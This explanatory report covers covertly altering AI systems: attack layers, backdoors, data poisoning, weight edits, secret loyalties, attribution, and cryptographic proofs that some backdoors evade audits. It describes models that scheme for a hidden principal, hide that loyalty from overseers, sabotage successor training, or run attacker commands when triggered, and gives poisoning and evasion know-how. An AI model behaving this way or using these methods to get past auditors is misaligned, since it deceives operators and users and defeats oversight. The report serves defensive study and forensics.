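# Covert Reprogramming of Foreign AI Systems by Unknown Actors: Methods, Forensics and Attribution

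## What it means to alter an AI system without its operator's knowledge

Covert reprogramming of an AI system means changing its behaviour without authorisation and without the knowledge of the organisation that runs it. The system might summarise intelligence for a ministry, write software for a bank or steer a drone. The person responsible might work for the developer, one of its suppliers or a foreign intelligence service, and in the hard cases the victim cannot tell which. Much of what computer security has learned from decades of dealing with tampering also applies to AI, but some of it does not because of how AI systems acquire their behaviour.

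A conventional program follows the code its programmers wrote. If someone adds a line that copies payroll records to a server abroad, an investigator will probably find it by comparing the current version with last month's. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, has no such line. It consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A training program sets these weights by repeatedly showing the model examples and adjusting the weights slightly each time to move its output towards what the developer wants.

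*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual training sequence. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge, mostly unvetted collection from the internet. Developers then fine-tune it on far smaller sets of good example answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the sort they prefer. Each round can teach the model something its developer never meant to teach, and the finished weights contain no readable statement of what it learned.

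Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), start from this difference. By AI integrity they mean that nobody has secretly or without authorisation changed a model, its training data or the machines that train and run it. The term belongs to an old triad in information security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Someone who steals a model's weights breaches confidentiality, and the victim's own copy goes on working exactly as before. Someone who knocks a data centre offline breaches availability, and customers notice at once. A breach of integrity leaves the service running and the secrets at home while the answers change. (Usage varies. Vassilev and colleagues count as an integrity violation any attack that bends the output to the attacker's purpose, even a single malicious message that leaves nothing behind. Covert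 reprogramming is narrower, since it takes a change that lasts.)

### Six layers

A covert change to an AI system can occur in any of six layers: the training data, the training code, the stored weights, the software that serves the model along with its standing instructions, the configuration and tools of an agent, and the hardware.

Training data is the layer that outsiders can reach most easily. Developers gather pre-training text from the public web, so anyone who can publish there can attempt data poisoning, which means placing material in the training data so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not intend. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot control whether the material survives the developer's filters, enters the training set or has the intended effect. They also show why filters alone offer weak protection. In an Anthropic experiment,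 250 documents, about 287,000 tokens (word fragments), were enough to plant a backdoor. If a very large model trains on 100 trillion tokens and a filter catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker needs a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the training text. This calculation is only illustrative, because it assumes that what worked on models of up to 13 billion weights also works on one several hundred times larger. Fine-tuning data is mostly private, so reaching it usually takes an insider, who can also read the filters and write material to get past them.

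Training code includes the developer's own scripts, the open-source libraries they call and the filters applied to training data. Someone who weakens a filter does not need to alter the data. Banerjee and Aarne exclude bugs planted in training infrastructure from their threat model, though they consider them quite plausible. The effect of altered code persists in the weights after the code is gone, so investigators need the version that ran during training, which may differ from the one in the repository today.

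Stored weights are files, which an intruder can edit or replace. Crude edits are detectable because zeroed weights are visible in the file, and random noise makes the model's error jump compared with the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) that developers keep during training. A model swap is more worrying. The intruder trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the legitimate one, which bypasses every check on the training data. The standard defence is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, which changes if any part of the file changes. An operator who regularly compares the hash of the running weights with a trusted copy of the original hash will catch a swap. Banerjee, in an essay that preceded the IAPS report, suspects that developers in a hurry skip such checks.

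A matching hash proves only that a file is the same as the one its publisher released. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, issued jointly by agencies of eight countries in March 2026, warns that a match does not show whether the file was changed before publication. Hashes are also of little use during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne see some promise in training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly, but repeating an ordinary training run does not produce identical results.

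The serving software loads the weights and passes messages in and out. It also supplies the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions to the model, written in ordinary language and placed before any user's message. Anyone who can edit the prompt can alter every later conversation within minutes, without retraining the model or changing the hash of its weights. An operator who rents a model over the internet depends on the provider to guard against such changes, because the weights and much of the software are on the provider's machines.

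An agent is a model that picks a tool, such as a web search or a command on a computer, reads the result and decides on the next step. Its behaviour also depends on files that few people think of as part of "the AI". Many agents read an instruction file at start-up and keep notes between sessions. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) finds that a malicious skill, an add-on package that gives an agent new abilities, can write into those files. The agent cannot tell such an entry from one its user wrote, and the entry usually remains after the skill is removed. Altered configuration can also redirect all of the agent's traffic, including passwords, to someone else's server. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) points out that a skill may be malicious from the start or become malicious through a silent update. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) separates the moment when content is inserted from the later moments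 when it activates, persists and spreads to other agents. Investigators should do the same, because an agent may misbehave in a session long after the one in which somebody altered it.

The bottom layer, hardware, consists of the processors, their firmware and the drivers that connect them to the layers above. NCSC-NZ treats most of the hardware risk as common to any computer, with some extra exposure because AI relies on specialised accelerator chips with their own drivers and firmware.

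These layers differ considerably in who can reach them. A supply-chain attack alters something the target obtains from others, which gives an outsider the supplier's access. The table shows who can reach each layer without first breaking into the operator or developer.

| Layer | Outsider | Supplier | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who publishes on the open web | Data vendors, labelling firms, makers of machine-generated data | Data and training staff, including on private fine-tuning sets |
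| Training code | Contributors to public libraries | Library maintainers, cloud providers | Engineers on the training team |
| Stored weights | No direct route | Publishers of downloadable models, hosting firms | Staff who can write to storage or approve a release |
| Serving software and system prompt | Contributors to public serving software | Model providers, hosting firms | Operations and product staff |
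| Agent configuration and tools | Authors of pages or files the agent reads | Publishers of skills and tools | Anyone who can edit the agent's files |
| Hardware | No direct route | Chip, firmware and server makers, data-centre operators | Data-centre and maintenance staff |

Someone with an insider's credentials gains everything in the last column except what requires being in the building. In most logs, that person is indistinguishable from the employee, because logs record which account was used rather than who used it.

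### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide integrity attacks by purpose. Model sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or more wasteful of computing power. Model subversion makes it serve the attacker's ends. NIST instead calls poisoning that degrades performance an attack on *availability*, and the eight-country guidance follows NIST. A reader who searches incident reports for "integrity" will therefore miss some sabotage.

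The IAPS report predicts that performance monitoring and standard tests will expose most sabotage. Banerjee is less sure in a footnote to his essay, because an attack could hurt real work without lowering test scores, and even a visible drop in performance may be hard to trace to its source. Neither thinks sabotage is the pressing danger. The IAPS report calls it unlikely while AI is not central to weapons development, and plausible once AI becomes central.

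A mild form of subversion is general bias, such as a model favouring one government's account of events on every topic. Poisoned data could produce this bias, and evaluators can find it by asking many politically sensitive questions. Even after they find it, people disagree about what a neutral answer would be, and it is very hard to trace the bias to particular examples among trillions of tokens.

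A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input or condition, the trigger, is present. Without the trigger, the model passes its tests. Banerjee and Aarne judge that backdoors are already feasible, and their report opens with an imagined case from 2028 in which Chinese intelligence poisons a popular coding agent so that it plants subtle security flaws in American software, and nobody notices for nine months. Banerjee doubts this story. A trigger as common as "American code" would fire so often that testers would probably find it before release, while an obscure trigger would stay hidden but affect only the few places where it occurs. This trade-off is the best reason to doubt that a simple backdoor could do damage on that scale. A rare trigger also has to reach the target somehow, and putting it there may leave traces of a second intrusion for an investigator to find.

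Secret loyalties are at the far end. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without the knowledge of operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a hostile state or the developer's own chief executive. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* adds two scales. The first is how widely the loyalty activates, from a single password to every conversation. The second is how much freedom the model has in its actions, from one fixed action to whatever would help the principal most. At the broad end of both scales, there is no fixed trigger to recover. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that the model instead acts on its own assessment of the situation, which can include the risk of getting caught.

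Researchers have already trained narrow loyalties into openly available models, and those models passed black-box tests, which examine only a model's answers. Broad loyalty, in which a model schemes for an attacker across many settings, is still a forecast. Banerjee and Aarne write that current models lack the intelligence, agency and situational awareness for this, though models may acquire them soon. They add that the method of attack may be the same as for a backdoor, and that the difference lies in what the model can do.

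Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) breaks the forecast into three conditions. First, the loyalty has to take hold as intended without causing obvious misbehaviour, which he thinks is already possible or nearly so. Second, the model has to be capable enough and well enough placed to do serious harm, which he expects once AI systems can carry out AI research and shape their own successors. Third, the model has to hide the loyalty from people who can read its intermediate reasoning and close off its private channels, which is the condition he is least certain about.

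He also argues that defenders have advantages. They can run the attacker's procedure themselves and study the traces it leaves. They can have models from different companies check one another, since one principal is unlikely to have reached them all. Testing for loyalty to each plausible principal is also feasible, because the list is short, with perhaps 25 high-priority people, plus 500 to 2,000 more if one counts every insider with access to training. He further claims that defenders need to catch each loyalty only once, because they can then shut out the culprit, but this depends on reliably tracing the loyalty to whoever planted it. A loyalty to a certain leader identifies a beneficiary, but someone who wanted that leader blamed could also have planted it.

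### Who might attempt it

Banerjee and Aarne rank states first among four kinds of attacker because they have money, skilled staff and a record of sabotaging other critical technologies. In their account, the consequences of getting caught deter states, so this deterrent is only as strong as the victim's ability to identify the culprit. They consider insiders moderately likely attackers, since insiders know the systems and where monitoring is thin but face prison. They single out executives, who can override security controls and pass off unusual access as business. In his follow-up, Banerjee names company leaders and states as the actors that worry him most.

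Terrorist groups are also moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed, since they are mostly limited to crude poisoning of public data. The last category is AI agents with their own goals. According to the report, models available when it was written probably could not carry out such an attack, but this would probably change in the near future. That judgement will go out of date sooner than any other in the report. The report leaves out ordinary criminals because theft and ransomware pay better for less work.

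Two analysts based these estimates on motive and means, not on a count of incidents. The categories overlap, since an engineer recruited by a foreign service is both an insider and a state actor.

### Three questions and six explanations

An operator whose model starts behaving oddly has to establish whether anyone changed anything, how they did it, and who they were. Evidence that answers one of these questions often leaves the others unanswered. If the running weights match the developer's hash, nobody swapped the file after release, and the cause lies in another layer or in something the model learned before the developer took the hash. If the weights do not match, the file changed, but a botched update can also cause a mismatch. Even investigators who fully understand the method may trace it only to an anonymous account that posted text to a public site. Attribution, which means identifying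 the machine, the people and the state or organisation behind an act, needs other kinds of evidence.

At first, at least six explanations are possible: a fault, a decision by the owner, an insider, a foreign state, a third party imitating that state, and an AI agent acting outside its instructions.

Investigators should check for faults first because they are common. NCSC-NZ lists poor or skewed training data as a supply-chain risk that is not an intentional attack, and models that keep learning during use can drift. A fault can even look like a backdoor, so a working trigger is poor proof of an attacker. Banerjee recounts how xAI's Grok 4 apparently absorbed so many posts by a well-known writer of jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, that a short prompt naming him switched those safeguards off. There is no evidence that he intended this.

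The owner may have wanted the behaviour. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that the leaders of AI projects could build systems secretly loyal to themselves, and the developer's records might then show only properly approved work. Outsiders can find it hard to tell design from accident. For example, when users found Grok 4 consulting Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions, xAI called the behaviour unintended. For a government that buys the model, an owner's secret decision is as much a breach of trust as an intrusion, though the culprit is different and the remedy probably is too.

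An insider with a personal grievance, an insider paid by a foreign state and a foreign operator using a stolen password can all leave the same log entry. To tell them apart, investigators need facts from outside the AI system, such as where the employee was, which device logged in and who paid whom. A third party imitating a state can make this harder by planting a false flag, which is evidence meant to make the act look like someone else's. Attackers can fake their language and working hours and borrow another group's tools, and a model's apparent political sympathies are no more reliable for identifying who altered it.

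An AI agent could now also alter a system without its operator's knowledge. Developers use their own models to write code and run experiments, which gives those models a way to interfere with the training of their successors. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists covert sabotage of next-generation training among the dangers of internal use. In such a case, the logs would show an approved tool working with valid credentials, and investigators would still have to find out whether a person had directed the sabotage.

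## What mathematical proofs say about finding a hidden change

An operator who suspects tampering will probably start by reading the source code, the version of a program that people write and can understand. Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), explains why clean source code proves less than it seems to.

A compiler translates source code into the binary file that a computer runs. Thompson's C compiler was itself a C program, so programmers used each version to build the next. He altered it so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password he had chosen. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he made a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source and put both changes back whenever someone rebuilt it. He could then delete both from the source. After that, rebuilding the compiler and the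 login program still produced a compromised login, "with no trace in source anywhere".

Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code protects people from code they cannot trust, and that the same trick would be even harder to find in a lower layer, such as a processor's microcode. But the finished binary can reveal an attack. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes, Thompson carried out the attack internally, and someone in another department noticed that each time the compiler compiled itself, its binary grew by one byte. The story is second-hand, but it fits the argument, since the clue was in the binary rather than the source code.

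In AI, the training process corresponds to the compiler and the weights to the binary. Clean training scripts and data therefore do not show that a model is free of tampering. An expert can inspect a suspicious binary instruction by instruction, but nobody can do this with billions of weights. That leaves testing the finished model, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would pass every test an auditor could feasibly run.

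### What "undetectable" means

In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it has held back. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The trigger is a whole family of inputs that only someone with the key can produce.

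To define undetectability, suppose an auditor receives a model that came either from honest training or from the backdoored version of the same training, and has to guess which. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient auditor,

|P(auditor answers "backdoored" for a backdoored model) − P(auditor answers "backdoored" for an honest one)| is negligible.

"Efficient" means that the auditor's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security setting comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. Both definitions describe how quantities change as n grows, so they alone do not determine how long an audit of a particular model would take.

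A backdoor is black-box undetectable if an auditor who can only submit inputs and look at the answers cannot detect it. White-box undetectability means that even an auditor with the training data and the complete model, including every weight, cannot detect it. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger, because a white-box auditor can run every black-box test and more.

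### A backdoor protected by a signature

The black-box theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and nearly all modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, every procedure for training a classifier has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient black-box auditor can distinguish from the original.

The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model gives the same answers as the original unless the input contains a valid signature. An auditor who found an input on which the two models disagreed would have forged a signature, so finding such an input is infeasible if forgery is.

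This holds even if the auditor can query the original model as well as the suspect one. Reading the weights does not help the auditor find a triggering input, but it may well reveal that the model contains a signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide. An auditor with the weights may therefore be able to show that a backdoor exists without triggering it.

The signature backdoor is also "non-replicable", meaning that seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. Investigators who recover triggered inputs from server logs could replay them to demonstrate the backdoor, but could not make more. Anyone who can make new ones on demand must hold the key. That would be useful evidence that they created the backdoor, but not conclusive, because they could have bought or stolen the key.

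### A backdoor in the random numbers

The white-box theorems cover a much narrower class of models. In a random-feature network, the trainer fills a single hidden layer with random numbers and trains only the output layer. An attacker can replace those random numbers with others that contain a hidden pattern but look random to anyone without the key. The training code and data stay as the client specified.

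For networks that use cosine functions (the Random Fourier Features method), telling the doctored numbers from genuine ones would require solving lattice problems (finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids). Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of these problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A second version, for networks built from ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input), rests on the assumption that it is hard to find a sparse pattern planted in random data.

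Thompson's problem applies here too. An auditor could verify every line of the training script and every training example and still miss the attack, because the tampering is in the random-number generator. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly. Either would require developers to treat random numbers as part of a model's provenance.

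Anyone who has seen one triggered input for the random-number backdoor can trigger any other, so a single captured example could expose the whole scheme to an investigator. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs that work even better than the planted ones. The 2022 proof therefore shows that the tampering can stay hidden, but not that it gives the attacker any power that others lack.

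Bogdanov and colleagues supply that missing part for a class of deep networks. Their backdoor lets its owner change an input substantially while the model's output hardly changes, which could make a system miss something it should flag. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such inputs. The backdoor is also *statistically* undetectable, which means that even with unlimited computing power, an auditor who looks only for differences between honest and backdoored models has only a small advantage. If the first layer compresses n input numbers into m, that advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For hundredfold compression, this limit is roughly 0.1.

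They point out that the same key could prove who trained a model. Anyone could check the proof with two queries, and nobody else could forge it. In a case of sabotage, that would help only if the culprit came forward or investigators seized the key.

### How far this is from a language model

One theorem, from Kalavasis and colleagues (2024), does apply to language models with white-box access. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. This obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use. The table compares this result with the others.

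| Result | What the auditor gets | Models covered | Gap to a current language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) | Answers only | Any classifier or numerical predictor | The weights may reveal it |
| Random-number backdoor (same paper) | Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random, untrained features | Language models have many trained layers |
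| Statistical backdoor (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Weights | Deep feedforward networks with a frozen random first layer, whole-number inputs, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences much | Language models train their first layer too |
| Obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues, 2024) | Weights | Broad classes of neural networks, including language models | Impractical, and even the "honest" model must contain obfuscated code |

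*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why the gap for the random-number backdoor is hard to close. The proof requires a known distribution of honest weights for the doctored weights to resemble. With random features, the trainer chooses the distribution, so it is known. A pre-trained model's weights come from a long training run, and nobody can write down their distribution.

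Researchers are nevertheless moving towards more realistic models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to modern image classifiers, including some that use the transformer architecture on which language models are based. It also discusses a construction that builds cryptographic functions into a language model's weights. No efficient search can elicit that model's hidden behaviour, even with access to the weights, but the construction is not fully white-box undetectable. None of these works yet gives a practical way to put a backdoor in a current language model so that the backdoor provably escapes an auditor who has the weights.

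### Poisoned data gives the attacker less

In all these constructions, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers, which usually requires an insider or a supplier. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), an outsider who can only slip examples into the training data is in a weaker position.

Suppose an attacker teaches a model a secret rule for recognising triggers by labelling training examples according to that rule. A defender with as many correctly labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker cannot prevent this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, because the model could not learn it either. A secret key does not help, because information about the key can reach the weights only through those same labels.

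Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule rose together when the key was a single secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when recovering the key meant solving a recognised hard problem in cryptography. The paper dates from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

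The defender needs labelled examples, for example from adversarial testing or the analysis of an incident. The result therefore helps an investigator whose logs contain triggered inputs much more than an auditor who has only a suspicion. The proof also does not cover attackers who craft the poisoned inputs themselves around the secret, edit weights or tamper with random numbers.

### Defence without finding the backdoor

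A defender may not need to judge the whole model if it can recognise a trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study whether this is possible in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. In their game, the attacker chooses an original function, and a trigger is then chosen at random. The attacker produces an altered function that differs from the original on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered one with its trigger, and has to say which.

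With unlimited computing power, the defender can be at most about 1 − c·d·ε confident, where c is a constant and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which that class of functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender trains new functions on small samples of the suspect model's own answers, then takes a vote of their answers to the new input. The samples are so small that most contain no altered answers, so the vote reflects normal behaviour. If the vote differs from the suspect model's answer, the input is probably a trigger.

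This defender therefore benefits when the backdoor fires rarely, although that makes the trigger harder to find in advance. But d for a large neural network is typically at least as large as its number of weights, so the guarantee would apply to a model with billions of weights only if the backdoor fired on fewer than one input in billions.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with realistic computing power can protect any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Defending decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, takes very little computation when inputs are uniformly random, because the defender only has to flag inputs that need an unusually long series. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. Neural networks can imitate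 such circuits, so no efficient defence works for every possible network either. Whether the networks that ordinary training produces are easier to defend remains an open question.

Christiano and colleagues assume that the trigger is chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it would find it too easy to plant an undetectable backdoor. This assumption favors the defender, since a real saboteur usually could choose the trigger. The game fits real sabotage better when the attacker needs the model to misbehave on an input that depends on later events.

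Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, try to remove a backdoor without looking for it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except on a random 15% of questions, and a user wants 20 + 30. The user picks a random number, say 7, asks the program for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then asks it to add the two results. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. Because the user never asks for 20 + 30 directly, an attacker gains nothing by corrupting the program's answer to that question.

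For machine learning, the method needs an assumption about the true answers but none about who built the model. If the truth is close to a linear formula in n variables, the defender can correct one prediction at a time with no new data, whereas training a replacement takes more examples as n grows. In the basic version, however, getting within δ of the right answer requires a model that is usually accurate to within δ/(20n). For 100 variables, that margin is 2,000 times smaller than δ. The paper has similar results for polynomial formulas and for some simple yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees.

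Nobody has shown that good answers to a chatbot's users have any such structure, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. The method also does not help with attribution, because it is designed to produce essentially the same clean output whether or not there was a backdoor. An operator who used it would need to keep an untouched copy of the suspect model as evidence.

Further training is a less reliable way to clean a model. The 2022 paper proves that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that it still gives the same answers but gradient descent, the standard training method, no longer changes it.

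### The arithmetic of blind testing

Without the weights or any captured examples, an investigator can still try large numbers of inputs. If each random test meets the trigger with probability p, then n independent tests meet it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

When p is one in a million, 100,000 tests give a probability of about 9.5%, and reaching 95% takes about 3 million tests. As a rule of thumb, 95% needs about 3/p tests, so a tenfold drop in p requires ten times as many tests.

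This assumes that testers recognise the bad behaviour. A refusal to answer is obvious, but testers may miss a subtle flaw in a page of computer code. If they catch only one triggered answer in ten, they need 30 million tests instead of 3 million. Even if they judge every answer correctly, 3 million clean results show with 95% confidence only that triggers make up less than about one in a million of the kind of inputs they sampled. The trigger could be far more common in inputs from the attacker's chosen target.

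Testing random inputs is hopeless if the hidden change responds only to a valid signature. If a random input has a 1 in 2^128 chance of carrying one, 95% confidence requires about 10^39 tests. At a billion tests a second, that would take more than 10^22 years.

Good guesses about the target help much more than extra tests. If intelligence about the likely target lets investigators choose inputs that meet the trigger one time in a thousand, about 3,000 tests are enough. Logs can also help. A service that handles 10 million requests a day would receive a one-in-a-million trigger about ten times a day, so its logs may already contain examples that testers would struggle to find.

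These proofs concern an investigator who has only the suspect model. They do not rule out detecting a change by comparing the model's weights with a trusted copy of the original. Comparing the two models' answers does not get around the signature theorem, which holds even when the auditor can query both. Comparing weights does not help if someone tampered with the random numbers before training began, because every checkpoint from that run comes from the tampered start.

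## Experiments that altered models through data, weights and hardware

Goldwasser and colleagues, and those who built on their work, proved how well someone could hide a change to a model. Experiments are needed to show how easily anyone can make such a change in a working language model. Researchers have altered models through the training data, the stored weights and the memory of the machine that runs them. In each case they gave themselves some access at the start, and getting that access is much of the difficulty of a real attack.

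### Early backdoors

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu and colleagues poisoned the training data of image classifiers so that a small patch added to a picture made the classifier mislabel it. Their attacker controlled all of the training because a client had outsourced it, as with the firm that trains the bank's loan model in Goldwasser and colleagues' example. A real attacker would have to win a training contract or infiltrate the company that had won it.

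*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), an Anthropic study, extended the idea to large language models and tested whether the backdoor would last. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the model misbehaved when the trigger was present and otherwise behaved normally, and that a range of safety-training methods failed to remove the behaviour. An operator therefore cannot assume that later training has removed an earlier backdoor. But the researchers planted the backdoor themselves, with full control of training, so the study did not test how an intruder could plant one.

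Later experiments have targeted systems more like those that companies now use. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments that poisoned the examples from which agents learn to use tools. It also lists two from 2026 in which tool-using and coding agents behaved normally unless triggered to act maliciously. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post by Microsoft's security researchers, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can let an attacker run code on a victim's machine.

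### Poisoned documents in the training data

An outsider who publishes text on the web has no control over how a model is trained and controls at most a tiny share of the training examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how few examples are enough to poison a model. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They assumed an attacker who can add a fixed number of documents with any content to the training set but has no other access.

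The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb for making the best use of a training budget, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set, which trained the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

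The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The team judged this by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and very high for random word fragments. The team counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as noticeably degraded text, and in the successful runs the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training.

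The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which nevertheless learned the backdoor just as well. (Banerjee and Aarne work from a lower figure, 287,000 tokens, but the difference is too small to affect their argument.)

Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training text, which one study set at 0.1%. At that rate, and at the average length of these documents, poisoning the 13-billion-weight model would take about 155,000 documents, and poisoning a model trained on 100 trillion tokens would take about 60 million. Dilution would then protect large models, and anyone trying to poison them would have to publish so many documents that the effort would be hard to miss. If the number needed stays near 250, dilution gives no protection. Collecting more text even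 helps the attacker, because it creates more places where 250 documents could slip in. Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects roughly cancel out: a larger model sees more clean text, but it also needs fewer examples to learn.

A campaign of 250 documents would be harder to investigate than one of 60 million, which would leave traces across many sites and accounts. One person with a few accounts might plant all 250, and in a training set of 100 trillion tokens, an investigator would have to find them among tens of billions of other documents.

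The team also tested the finding on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published intermediate checkpoints and training code. They taught a half-trained version with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. A similar-looking but different phrase did not set off the backdoor, so an investigator who guesses a trigger almost correctly may get no hint of being close.

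When the team continued training on clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they declined to draw a rule from only three cases. The team also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. As in pre-training, success depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples.

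All of these behaviours are simple. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it in a model straight out of pre-training, whereas many other backdoors appear only after task-specific fine-tuning. Gibberish is also crude sabotage, since any user who saw it would notice. In Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical case, the model has to recognise a broad class of customers and write code for them that looks competent but contains a subtle flaw. These experiments do not show that 250 documents would be enough to teach a model to do that. It might need several times as many, or it might not learn the behaviour at all.

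But the gap is narrowing. Zeng and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which poisoned pre-training data made agents run commands when they encountered a trigger, and the backdoor survived later training on clean data. This addresses one objection to the gibberish result, that a developer's later training might remove the behaviour.

A real attacker would still have to get the poisoned documents into the training set. A filter that caught 60% of 250 documents would leave 100, which was too few in this experiment, so the attacker would need to publish more and accept a greater chance that someone notices. Souly and colleagues could examine their models throughout training, but an outsider learns whether the poison worked only when the developer releases the model, perhaps a year after the attacker published the documents. Developers often rely on outside contractors for fine-tuning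 data, and an attacker might infiltrate them, but Souly and colleagues say that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less.

### Editing a handful of neurons

Someone who can write to a model's stored weights can alter the model without waiting for a training run. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), Lazarus, a technique the company published in November 2026, turns a capable model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons.

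A neuron in a language model computes one number from the text so far, and that number shifts the model's next output. Many neurons are nearly dormant, meaning that removing them barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. Zeng and colleagues rewrote a few dormant neurons in the model's last processing block so that they stayed inactive until a trigger appeared, then fired in turn, each forcing one chosen token into the output. A seven-token command takes about seven neurons.

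Even a short command can do a lot of harm, because it can fetch and start a much longer program. The damage then depends on what the agent is allowed to do. A chatbot with no tools would only print an odd line of text, but an agent with passwords and internet access would give the attacker roughly the same access as the user who started it.

The attacker in this study can change a model's weights before deployment but cannot tamper with the system prompt, the agent software or the computer on which the agent runs. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as ways to get that access. An insider might already have it, as might anyone who offers a modified model for download, because many people who run open models use a third party's compressed or fine-tuned version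 instead of the original release.

Zeng and colleagues tested three open models: Nemotron-Terminal-8B from Nvidia, Qwen3.6-27B from Alibaba and Gemma-4-31B-IT from Google. Their main test used a harmless command that prints a short message. In the Nemotron model, they edited seven of the roughly 12,000 neurons in one layer. After they fitted the edit to only 23 recorded agent sessions, the model predicted the complete command in at least 98.8% of new sessions that contained the trigger. When they used about 2,400 sessions, the figure was 99.7% for a trigger in the agent's working text.

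The other models were harder to backdoor, although the paper's abstract calls them "equally vulnerable". With the same 23 sessions, the attack on Qwen succeeded 51% of the time, and with about 2,400 sessions it succeeded 83.7% of the time. That is still a serious backdoor, since an agent may encounter the trigger many times, but an attacker who needed it to work on one particular occasion would run a real risk of failure.

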